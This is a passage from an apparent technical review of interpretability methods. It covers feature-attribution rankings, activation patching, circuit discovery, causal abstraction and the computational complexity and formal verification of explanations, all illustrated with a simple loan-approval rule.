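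If all the weights are 1, AxFi is the Deegan–Packel index for contrastive sets. It gives income 1/2 and the other two features 1/4 each at both banks, so it does not distinguish the banks either. On data about released prisoners, Huang and colleagues found that AxFi and Deegan–Packel scores based on sufficient reasons often ranked different features highest, even though the contrastive sets and sufficient reasons determine each other.

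### Tests of top-ranked features

People often use only the top-ranked features, so researchers have tested whether those features are sufficient or necessary. The software can also introduce errors. Huang and Marques-Silva compared SHAP's estimates with exact Shapley values for 3,200 inputs, and the rankings agreed completely for only 113.

Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, tested SHAP and LIME on four classifiers that predict whether drilling will find oil or gas, using data on more than 200 drilled sites with 35 attributes each. They measured a feature's necessity by how often changing it alone altered the prediction. They measured its sufficiency by copying its value into sites with the opposite prediction and counting how often the prediction switched. They expected both scores to fall steadily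 from the top of a ranking to the bottom, but in some cases a higher-ranked feature was less necessary or less sufficient than one below it.

This expectation is too demanding, because necessity and sufficiency can rank the same features differently. Testing features one at a time also misses substitutes, such as savings and a guarantor under the loan rule. An earlier measure by Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues (2021) also counts how often changing one feature alone can reverse a prediction. Watson and colleagues criticise that measure for assuming the features are independent, and Chowdhury and colleagues make the same assumption.

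For images, Bharti and colleagues tested whole regions. They scaled each method's pixel scores to between 0 and 1, kept the pixels above a threshold, and measured the sufficiency and necessity of what remained. On 20 brain scans, several established methods found small sufficient regions at thresholds below 0.1. At higher thresholds, only the methods that optimised sufficiency directly still found such regions. As with the pictures of smiling faces, none of the established methods found necessary regions.

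The best result for a Shapley ranking is still from Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick, though their model was only a small decision tree. The three features ranked highest were sufficient almost as often as any three features could be. The researchers' value function was 1 for contrastive sets, so by the argument about reversed orders, their Shapley values were also the scores that the critics of SHAP recommend.

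## Is a sufficient circuit the mechanism the model uses?

A few of a model's components can be enough to produce a behaviour, just as a few features can be enough for a prediction. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small transformer that recognises the sprays of particles that top quarks produce in a collider. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random top-quark spray above a random spray of another kind. Six of its 16 attention heads kept 97.3% of the full model's score, although guessing would keep at least half of it.

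The six heads in Rai and Ganguly's circuit are sufficient, but that does not show that the model relies on them. About four in a hundred random sets of six heads did at least as well, so roughly 320 of the 8,008 possible sets would meet the same standard. Rai and Ganguly also traced how the heads in their circuit influence one another, which is further evidence for it.

### Restoring and corrupting

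*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why the two directions of activation patching answer different questions. Both use a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. Denoising tests whether clean activations are sufficient by copying them into the corrupted run and seeing which ones restore the behaviour. Noising tests whether clean activations are necessary by replacing them with corrupted ones in the clean run and seeing which replacements break the behaviour.

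We can treat the loan rule as a circuit. The clean run uses the applicant with all three assets, and the corrupted run uses an applicant with none.

| Values copied | Clean values into the rejected run | Corrupted values into the approved run |
|---|---|---|
| income | reject | reject |
| savings | reject | approve |
| guarantor | reject | approve |
| income, savings | approve | reject |
| income, guarantor | approve | reject |
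| savings, guarantor | reject | reject |

Restoring any single input does not recover the approval, and corrupting a single input breaks it only if that input is income. Someone who patched one input at a time, even in both directions, would wrongly conclude that savings and the guarantor play no part, because their roles appear only when we patch several inputs together.

For this rule, restoring a set works exactly when the set is sufficient, and corrupting it works exactly when it is contrastive. This is not true in general, because patching compares the clean run with one corrupted run instead of every possible input. For the debt rule, the corrupted run has to use an applicant with a debt and no guarantor, so both runs include a debt and patching it changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda's example uses prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden, which a model should complete with their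 countries. Patching between the prompts can find the components that distinguish the two leaders, but not those that detect that the answer should be a country.

The results also depend on where a component is in the model. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then combines the two words to produce the answer. Restoring the neuron's output is enough to recover the answer, because that output already reflects clean versions of everything before it. Yet corrupting the head, the neuron or either word disrupts the answer. A set of components that restores a behaviour may therefore be only part of the circuit.

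### Searching in both directions

If a component needs both of its inputs, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not repair it. If either input is enough, restoring one repairs the component, but corrupting only one does not break it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to classify the connections in a circuit. It labels a connection "and" if only corruption finds it, and "or" if only restoration does. Connections that both methods find contribute additively.

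One test of the labels used GPT-2 small on the task of completing sentences about Mary and John. Removing one "and" connection did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one "or" connection did little. The "or" connections came almost entirely from heads that did the same job, while the "and" connections usually came from heads that did different jobs.

On three tasks, Chen and colleagues also compared circuits found by a combined search with circuits of the same size found using corruption alone. Removing the combined circuits damaged the model more, which suggests that they included more of the alternative routes. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. For one search method, the average difference between runs fell by about 510 connections in the largest circuits for the Mary and John task, which had 5,000 connections. But both kinds of circuit reproduced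 the model's outputs about equally well on their own, so a test of sufficiency alone would not have detected the improvement.

Their theory assumes that each "and" or "or" leads directly to the output, but in the loan rule, "savings or guarantor" leads into an "and" with income. Suppose a search patches one input at a time and leaves the patch in place whenever the output does not change. The two directions together find all three inputs in the order income, savings, guarantor, but miss savings in the order savings, guarantor, income. In the second order, corrupting savings changes nothing because the applicant still has a guarantor, and restoring them changes nothing because the income is still missing.

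### Backup components

When researchers switch off one of the name-copying heads in the Mary and John circuit, other heads that normally contribute little take over its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Measuring the head's importance by switching it off would capture only the remaining 30%. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that redundancy can make a feature look dispensable even though the model uses it.

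A backup differs from a component that always works alongside another. Suppose one version of the loan program always checks both savings and the guarantor, while another checks for a guarantor only if the applicant has no savings. In both versions, income and a guarantor are enough for approval, and patching the inputs gives the same results. But the second version approves the applicant with all three assets without reading the guarantor input. To discover this, we have to look at which checks ran before we patched anything.

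### Which claim each experiment supports

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often claim more than their experiments establish. It sorts claims using Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions, which separates associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single case. Its running example is a language model that refuses some requests.

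| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activations predict refusals | They contain information about refusals | Whether the model uses this information |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | They affect refusals on the tested prompts | Whether they are the only mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new prompts |
| For one prompt, different activations would have led to a refusal | They made the difference in that case | What would happen with other prompts |

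Patching experiments provide the kind of evidence in the middle row. When we call a set of components "the mechanism", we claim that the model needs them and that nothing else produces the behaviour. Sufficiency supports neither claim, because a different set may also be sufficient, in which case the model may not need this one.

Joshi and colleagues use "sufficient" in a weak sense, requiring only that the intervention shift the average output. Corrupting the income input also does that. Restoring a behaviour is a stronger result, but the argument still applies, because income with savings and income with a guarantor each restore the approval.

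They add that necessity is a counterfactual claim, which experiments on average behaviour cannot establish. We can rerun a network on the same prompt with one component changed, but we still have to decide what else to hold fixed. For example, switching off a name-copying head changes the output only a little if its backups can respond, but much more if we hold the backups at their original values.

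In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could infer more from roughly half the claims than the evidence supported. This figure depends on how readers interpret words such as "encodes", which researchers may use by convention without making a causal claim, so it is better evidence of ambiguous language than of false results.

### Patches that use a dormant route

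A patch can also succeed by opening a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden values:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The signal passes through $h_3$. The output ignores $h_1$, and $h_2$ is always 0, so neither contributes anything in a normal run.

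Suppose the input is 3 and we patch from a run whose input is 5, but only along the direction in which $h_1$ and $h_2$ rise together. The two runs differ by 2 in $h_1$ and by 0 in $h_2$. The patch splits this difference equally between the two units, so the hidden values go from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, the same as if we had patched $h_3$. Judging only by the output, we would conclude that this direction carries the signal, although the patch worked by activating $h_2$, which the network never uses.

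Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. Each layer has a block of 3,072 neurons that feed into only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the neurons' activity have no effect on the block's output. Earlier work on the Mary and John task had found no significant role for this block in layer 8. Makelov's team used an optimiser to search it for a direction that would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed.

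| Patch in layer 8 | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| the whole block | −8% |
| the direction that the optimiser found | 46.7% |
| the same direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% |
| the ineffective part alone | 0% |

Patching the whole block slightly strengthened the right answer, yet patching one direction within it removed almost half of the model's preference for that answer. If that direction carried the model's own signal, subtracting a part of it that cannot affect the output should have made little difference. A direction in the residual stream, the running total that all the layers read from and add to, was more convincing. Patching it removed 140.7% of the preference, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong name. After a similar subtraction, the figure was still 127.5%.

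One objection is that the block might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, and that the patch just separates them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because their results suggest that such directions exist in every block between two components that communicate. They admit that the distinction is artificial in the three-value network, since rotating the hidden coordinates makes the misleading direction play the role of $h_3$. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

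### How many explanations fit one network?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that pass the usual tests in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible part of this network as a separate circuit and found 85 that computed the function perfectly. Each circuit's neurons had an average of 535.8 interpretations as logic gates, or about 45,500 in total across the 85 circuits.

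They also worked in the opposite direction, choosing an algorithm first and then looking for it in the network. They tested only two candidate algorithms, but 159 ways of matching an algorithm's steps to the neurons got a perfect score for interchange interventions, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced these numbers, but the reduction levelled off after four functions. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behaviour.

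The 45,500 interpretations are weaker evidence than they seem, because Méloux and colleagues required each circuit to be sufficient but did not require that removing it break the network. The 159 matches are more troubling, since they had already passed an intervention test. But the researchers count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, and a network with redundant parts could contain both.

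All these networks are tiny compared with language models. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

### When the map does the computing

Interchange interventions rely on a map between the network's internal values and the variables in the explanation. Denis Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that causal abstraction becomes uninformative if any map is allowed. The two loan programs illustrate how this can happen.

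Suppose someone claims that the nested program secretly performs the paired program's two checks. We look at the nested program right at the start, when it holds the three inputs and has not computed anything. One lookup table translates the inputs into the results of the two checks, and another translates the results back into inputs:

| Income and savings? | Income and guarantor? | Inputs written back |
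|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | all three |
| yes | no | income, savings |
| no | yes | income, guarantor |
| no | no | none |

We can now replace either result with another applicant's, write the corresponding inputs back and run the nested program. Its decision always matches the one the paired program would make, so the claim gets a perfect score. Yet the nested program never performs either check, because it uses the lookup tables instead.

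The trick works only if the internal values still contain the necessary information. It would not work in reverse on the results of the paired program's two checks, because when both checks fail, we cannot tell whether the applicant has backing.

### Restricting the maps and testing in both directions

One remedy is to restrict the maps. Méloux and colleagues note that interchange interventions normally assume a separate group of neurons for each variable. That assumption rules out the lookup tables above, because both checks need the income input. But a map could still calculate backing from the savings and guarantor inputs at the start of any program, including the paired one.

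Restricting each variable to a single direction in the network's activations would not rule out the misleading patch in GPT-2, which used a single direction. It could also exclude correct explanations, since Joshi and colleagues point out that a concept may occupy several dimensions. Probes trained on different data may then find different directions, each capturing only part of the concept.

Another remedy is to require more than one kind of test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts evidence for a circuit as strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly rate one successful intervention as moderate evidence for a mechanism, and ask for tests of alternative routes before calling the evidence stronger.

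These tests would catch many mistakes, but more than one circuit can pass them in both directions. Under the loan rule, restoring income and savings brings back the approval, and corrupting them removes it. The same is true of income and a guarantor. Checking circuit completeness would show that each circuit leaves something out, but researchers cannot check it fully in a large network.

### Accepting equivalent explanations

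If several explanations fit equally well, we can ask which models share them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Its method compares two models without specifying either interpretation.

The method makes variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. It then compares the internal representations of the models and their variants. If each model is always closer to its own variant than to the other model, the score is 0. If the variant and the other model are the closer one equally often, the score is 1.

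Sun and Toneva tested this on transformers they had programmed by hand to check whether ten numbers were a rearrangement of 1 to 10, using six algorithms with 100 variants of each. Models with the same algorithm scored high when compared with one another. The four algorithms that sorted the numbers averaged 0.43 against each other and 0.01 against the two that counted them.

They also compared GPT-2 models with the Pythia family on the Mary and John task, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. The average score was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. The method could save a lot of work if an explanation of a small model also applies to a larger one. But it requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, and for these models it relied on published circuits. If a published circuit is sufficient but omits a backup,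 the method will treat the backup as irrelevant.

### Judging explanations by their use

Some researchers would rather judge an explanation by what people can do with it. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues answered Makelov and colleagues by arguing that their search for directions still lets people predict and control a model. In 2025, Nanda and colleagues argued more broadly for measuring progress by performance on well-chosen practical tasks.

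Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a task supports wider conclusions only if it rules out explanations that would do equally well on that task but fail elsewhere. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. Suppose every applicant in a test has either both savings and a guarantor or neither. An explanation that mentions only income and savings would predict every decision in the test, but it would fail for an applicant with an income and a guarantor who has no savings.

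This is a good argument against relying on a single test, but it doesn't mean that every user needs a unique explanation. Joshi and colleagues themselves suggest that different tasks require different degrees of precision. Steering a model's behaviour may only require finding a group of dimensions that together contain a concept, whereas editing a particular fact requires separating the individual elements. Similarly, an auditor who only wants to predict the bank's decisions can use an explanation of either loan program, but a programmer who has to remove the savings check needs to know which program the bank runs.

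## Can guaranteed explanations be computed for large models?

Eight cases are enough to check any claim about what the loan rule decides. For a larger model, the amount of computation needed depends on the type of model and on what is guaranteed about the explanation. Complexity theory describes how that amount grows in the worst case, and recent experiments show what current solvers can handle in practice.

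### Three levels of difficulty

A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Doubling the number of features might multiply the work by four or eight. The class NP contains yes/no problems for which we can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one is hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method can solve an NP-hard problem.

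The class $\Sigma_2^P$ contains problems that ask whether some choice works against every response, such as "Is there a set of five features that guarantees approval, whatever values the other features take?" Under standard assumptions, we could not solve the hardest problems in this class with a polynomial number of calls to a solver that answered every NP question instantly.

Decision trees avoid half of this difficulty. A tree asks about one feature at a time until it reaches a decision. To check a proposed set, we follow every path that agrees with the fixed answers and see whether any path ends in a different decision. Finding a smallest sufficient set is still NP-hard, because there are so many sets to try. For a neural network, even checking one set is hard, and the search becomes $\Sigma_2^P$-hard. Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved both results in 2020, and Bassan and colleagues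 set them beside later ones:

| Explanation of one prediction | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| smallest sufficient set | NP-hard | $\Sigma_2^P$-hard |
| minimal sufficient reason | polynomial | one hard check per feature |
| smallest contrastive set | polynomial | NP-hard |
| minimal probabilistic sufficient set | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The smallest contrastive set is easy to find for a decision tree because we can count how many of the applicant's answers disagree with each path to a different decision. The answers that disagree with the lowest-count path form the set. Explaining tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many trees, is hard in much the same way as explaining neural networks.

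The last row is surprising because a probabilistic guarantee is weaker than a strict one. But learning a feature's value can lower the probability of the decision, as with the debt rule, so the deletion algorithm may not return a minimal set.

### Explaining a whole model can be easier

Bassan and colleagues show that averaging over all applicants removes this obstacle. The global degree of sufficiency of a set $S$ is the probability that two random applicants with the same answers on $S$ get the same decision.

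This probability never falls when we add a feature to $S$, a property called monotonicity. Suppose the model approves a fraction $p$ of the applicants with the same known answers. Two random members of this group get the same decision with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Learning another answer splits the group, and because this function is convex, its average over the smaller groups is at least as high. Under the debt rule with coin flips, learning the debt raises the global degree from 5/8 to 3/4, although it lowers our applicant's probability of approval from 3/4 to 1/2.

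Two further properties describe how much a feature adds when more is already known. A value function is supermodular if the gain never shrinks:

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \leq v(S' \cup \{i\}) - v(S') \quad \text{whenever } S \subseteq S' \text{ and } i \notin S'.$$

It is submodular if the gain never grows. The table shows what the guarantor adds under the loan rule with coin flips, first for the applicant who has everything and then averaged over all applicants.

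| Already known | Gain for this applicant | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| savings | 0 | 1/16 |
| income | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| income, savings | 0 | 1/8 |

For the single applicant, the gain falls when we already know her savings and rises when we already know her income, so her value function is neither submodular nor supermodular. The average gain, however, only grows as we know more features. Bassan and colleagues prove that global sufficiency is supermodular for every model if the features are independent.

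Global contrastive sets behave in the opposite way. Their value is the probability that redrawing the features in $S$ changes the decision, which is 1 minus the global sufficiency of the remaining features. The function is therefore submodular, meaning that the gain from adding a feature never increases as $S$ grows. Redrawing the guarantor adds 1/8 on its own, but only 1/32 if we are already redrawing income and savings.

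Because of monotonicity, the deletion algorithm again returns a minimal set. It takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. If we use a fixed dataset in place of the distribution, it also takes polynomial time for any model we can run quickly, including a large neural network. The corresponding problems for single predictions are NP-hard.

The other two properties help us find small sets. If we start with no features and keep adding the one that helps most, the resulting contrastive set is larger than the smallest possible one by at most a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of records. The bound for sufficient sets is looser. For single predictions, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any such bound unless P equals NP, even if the dataset has only one record.

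These results are strong, but they explain a model as a whole, not its individual predictions. At a threshold of 0.8, income alone explains the loan rule globally, with a degree of 13/16, but it does not explain the approval of the applicant who has everything, where its degree is 3/4. A model can also have almost $2^n$ minimal global explanations, so the one the algorithm returns may be arbitrary. If a dataset replaces the distribution, the guarantee covers only that dataset.

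### Smallest explanations for additive networks

For single predictions, researchers use neural network verifiers. A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a forbidden output. Unless it runs out of time, it either proves that no input in the region produces that output or finds one that does. Verification is NP-hard, so a practical method must make few queries or easy ones.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, achieve both by restricting the model. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up the results:

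$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x_i).$$

Suppose an applicant's score is 7 points above the cut-off. Letting one feature vary could lower it by up to 6 points, and letting each of three others vary could lower it by up to 2. The losses add up, so freeing the three smaller features together lowers the score by at most 6 points, and the first feature alone is the smallest sufficient set. If the deletion algorithm frees the first feature instead, it can't free any others, and it returns a set of three.

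The method uses a verifier to narrow down each feature's largest possible loss until it can sort the features by it. A binary search then finds how many features to fix. For 20 features, the search needs about five queries to the full model, while the deletion algorithm needs 20. Sorting takes more queries, but only to the small networks, and they can run in parallel. Sorting takes longer when two losses are nearly equal, but the total number of queries is at most proportional to the size of the model's description.

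| Dataset | Features in explanation | Deletion, two orders | Time | Deletion, two orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast cancer | 4.0 | 16.6, 16.3 | 36 s | 635 s, 637 s |
| credit | 3.8 | 12.4, 3.8 | 133 s | 474 s, 408 s |
| home equity loans | 5.6 | 15.6, 9.5 | 318 s | 146 s, 250 s |

The new method was slower on the home equity loans, and its guarantees cover only a small region around each input. Even so, verification caught many errors that sampling missed. When the researchers replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, the explanations took only five to seven seconds, but the verifier confirmed just 31% of them on the credit data and 25% on the home equity data.

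### Adding interactions between features

An additive model cannot represent the loan rule's score, in which savings matter only if the applicant has an income. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) allow components that use several features at once. They prove that finding a smallest sufficient set then becomes $\Sigma_2^P$-hard again, even if each component uses at most a fixed number of features.

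We can no longer get the total loss by adding the components' separate losses, because components can share a feature. Suppose one component contributes −2 if the applicant has no savings and 3 if she does, while another contributes 3 without savings and −2 with them. The total is 1 either way, so we can leave her savings free. But the two components' worst cases, which can't occur together, add up to −4.

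One solution is to accept this pessimistic total. Refaeli and colleagues call a set strongly sufficient if it guarantees the decision even when components assume different values for the same free feature. Such a set is always sufficient, but it may be larger than necessary. The other solution is exact. It merges components that share features, directly or through a chain of other components, and treats each merged group as one component. This is practical only if the interactions are sparse enough to keep every group small.

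For both methods, the number of solver rounds grows at most linearly with the size of the model's description. On nine tabular datasets, with models that include interactions between pairs of features, the exact method gave smaller explanations on average than either version of the deletion algorithm. On the home equity loan data, its explanations contained 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62%, and took 12 minutes instead of about 50. Strong sufficiency produced the smallest explanations on only four of the nine datasets. On data about criminal defendants, its explanations contained 51% of the features, compared with 40% for the better deletion order.

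More complex interactions between features improve accuracy, but explanations soon become hard to compute. On a bike-sharing dataset, accuracy rose from 91.6% with pairs of features to 93.0% with groups of four. The exact method solved every case with pairs and triples, but groups of four were much harder.

### Guarantees for circuits

A circuit's guarantee concerns parts of the network instead of input features. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use verifiers to prove two kinds of agreement between a circuit $C$ and the full network $G$. For the first, they set the removed components to fixed values, such as zero, and require the outputs to stay close throughout a region of inputs:

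$$|f_C(z) - f_G(z)| \leq \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the region}.$$

The second kind covers a range of patches. On a few chosen inputs, the circuit must agree with the network for every set of values that an input in the region would give the removed components. Ordinary activation patching tests only one or a few of these sets. To prove either kind of agreement, Hadad and colleagues join the circuit and the network into one larger network and use the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs.

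They tested four image networks with 8 to 72 components each. Circuits checked only on sample inputs agreed throughout the region in 10% to 47% of cases. Using the verifier during the search guaranteed agreement and made the circuits only slightly larger, but it raised the average search time from less than a second to between 3 and 50 minutes.

Robustness to patches was harder to achieve with a small circuit. For the network with 72 components, the circuits contained 66 on average and took 90 minutes to find. An explanation that keeps more than 90% of the network's components does little to simplify it.

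### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four meanings of "minimal". In their example, a network combines the outputs of six components by "exclusive or" (XOR), which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The first component outputs $x_2$, the second and third output $x_1$, the fourth and fifth output $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, and the sixth always outputs 0. The whole network outputs $x_2$.

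| Kind | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| quasi-minimal | at least one component is essential | components 1 to 5 |
| locally minimal | no single component is removable | 1, 2, 3 |
| subset-minimal | no group of components is removable | 2, 4 |
| cardinally minimal | no smaller circuit works | 1 |

Testing components one at a time is not enough. In the circuit {1, 2, 3}, removing any one component changes the output, but removing 2 and 3 together does not, because their effects cancel out.

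Federico Adolfi and colleagues introduced quasi-minimality in their 2025 study of the complexity of circuit discovery. They found that many versions of the problem are intractable, and that allowing approximate answers often does not help. We should expect this because of a connection with sufficient sets. If each component copies one input feature, a circuit that keeps the decision the same under every patch is a sufficient set, so finding the smallest such circuit is at least as hard as finding the smallest sufficient set. Finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes only a logarithmic number of checks, but the circuit may contain many useless parts.

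If adding components to a circuit never breaks its agreement with the network, one pass of the deletion algorithm finds a subset-minimal circuit. The duality between sufficient and contrastive sets then also has a counterpart for circuits, which gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that this monotonicity holds if the patches cover the whole input region and any two partial sets of internal values can occur together. Ordinary networks often fail the second condition. For example, if two neurons both activate exactly when an applicant has savings, no input activates only one of them.

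Mechanistic explanations can also help prove how accurate a model is. Jason Gross and colleagues did this in 2024 for small transformers that pick the largest number from a list. The simplest proof runs the model on every possible list, or almost 17 million for lists of four numbers between 0 and 63. An explanation of the mechanism allows a shorter proof that covers many lists at once, but this proof usually guarantees a lower accuracy because it must assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Wilson Wu and colleagues later applied the approach to networks that learn the operations of mathematical groups.

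### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) work with much larger models, but their guarantee is different and concerns how a circuit depends on the examples used to find it. Researchers usually find a circuit by running a search on a set of examples, and replacing a few examples can change the result. Anani and colleagues delete each example with probability $p$, run the search on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep a component if they are confident that it would appear in more than a fraction $\tau$ of such runs.

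An edit to the dataset can affect a run only if the edited example survives the deletion. With $r$ edits, all of them disappear with probability $p^r$, so the edits can change a component's share by at most $1 - p^r$. The share therefore stays above one half if

$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad \text{or} \quad r \leq \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p}.$$

The image experiments use $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, which allows one edit. Larger datasets tolerate more deletion, and the guarantee reached 59 edits in some experiments.

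The theorem states that the edited dataset leads to the same certified decision, but this formula guarantees only the same majority. Suppose the search always includes a component unless one particular example is present, and adding that example lowers the component's share from 100% to 60%. The component still has a majority, but its share is too low for the method to certify it again.

A stable explanation may also fail to match the model's behaviour. A search that always returned the same ten neurons would be perfectly stable but explain nothing. On a set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits for an image network were right 94% of the time and the full network only 7%, so the circuits do not reproduce the network's behaviour on these images. The higher score does not show that the circuits are better classifiers, because each was tested only on images of its own class. A circuit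 that always answered "crocodile" would get a perfect score for crocodiles.

The results for GPT-2 small are more convincing. On completing sentences about Mary and John, the certified circuit kept full accuracy with 13% of the network's connections, while the circuit found by the ordinary search needed 30%.

### Small proofs or large estimates?

The largest language model that Anani and colleagues tested, GPT-2 small, has about 124 million parameters. Some open language models released in 2025 have about a trillion, roughly 8,000 times as many. The gap is much wider for guarantees that a circuit agrees with its network. The largest network that Hadad and colleagues verified, a traffic sign classifier, has about 270,000 parameters, judging by its layer sizes.

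Faster verifiers will narrow this gap, but they are unlikely to close it for unrestricted networks because of the hardness results. Those results concern the worst case, so some trained networks may still be easy to explain. But success on small networks is weak evidence about large ones, since the computation required can grow exponentially with network size.

Estimates scale much better than guarantees. If we can run a model, we can test an explanation on a random sample and put an upper bound on its error rate with high confidence, and the number of runs needed does not depend on the number of parameters. But this test can miss rare exceptions. Most of the sampled explanations of home equity loans failed verification. Because a single exception anywhere in the region was enough for an explanation to fail, they may still have been right for almost every applicant.

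Whether an estimate is enough therefore depends on how much harm an exception could do. An estimate is enough for predicting a model's usual behaviour, but not if someone, such as a dishonest applicant or a hacker, may search for the exceptions on purpose. A bank can often avoid the problem by choosing a model that is easier to verify, since credit data usually have only a few dozen features and an additive network with a few interactions may be accurate enough. Developers of language models do not yet have a comparable alternative, so their explanations have to rest on estimates.
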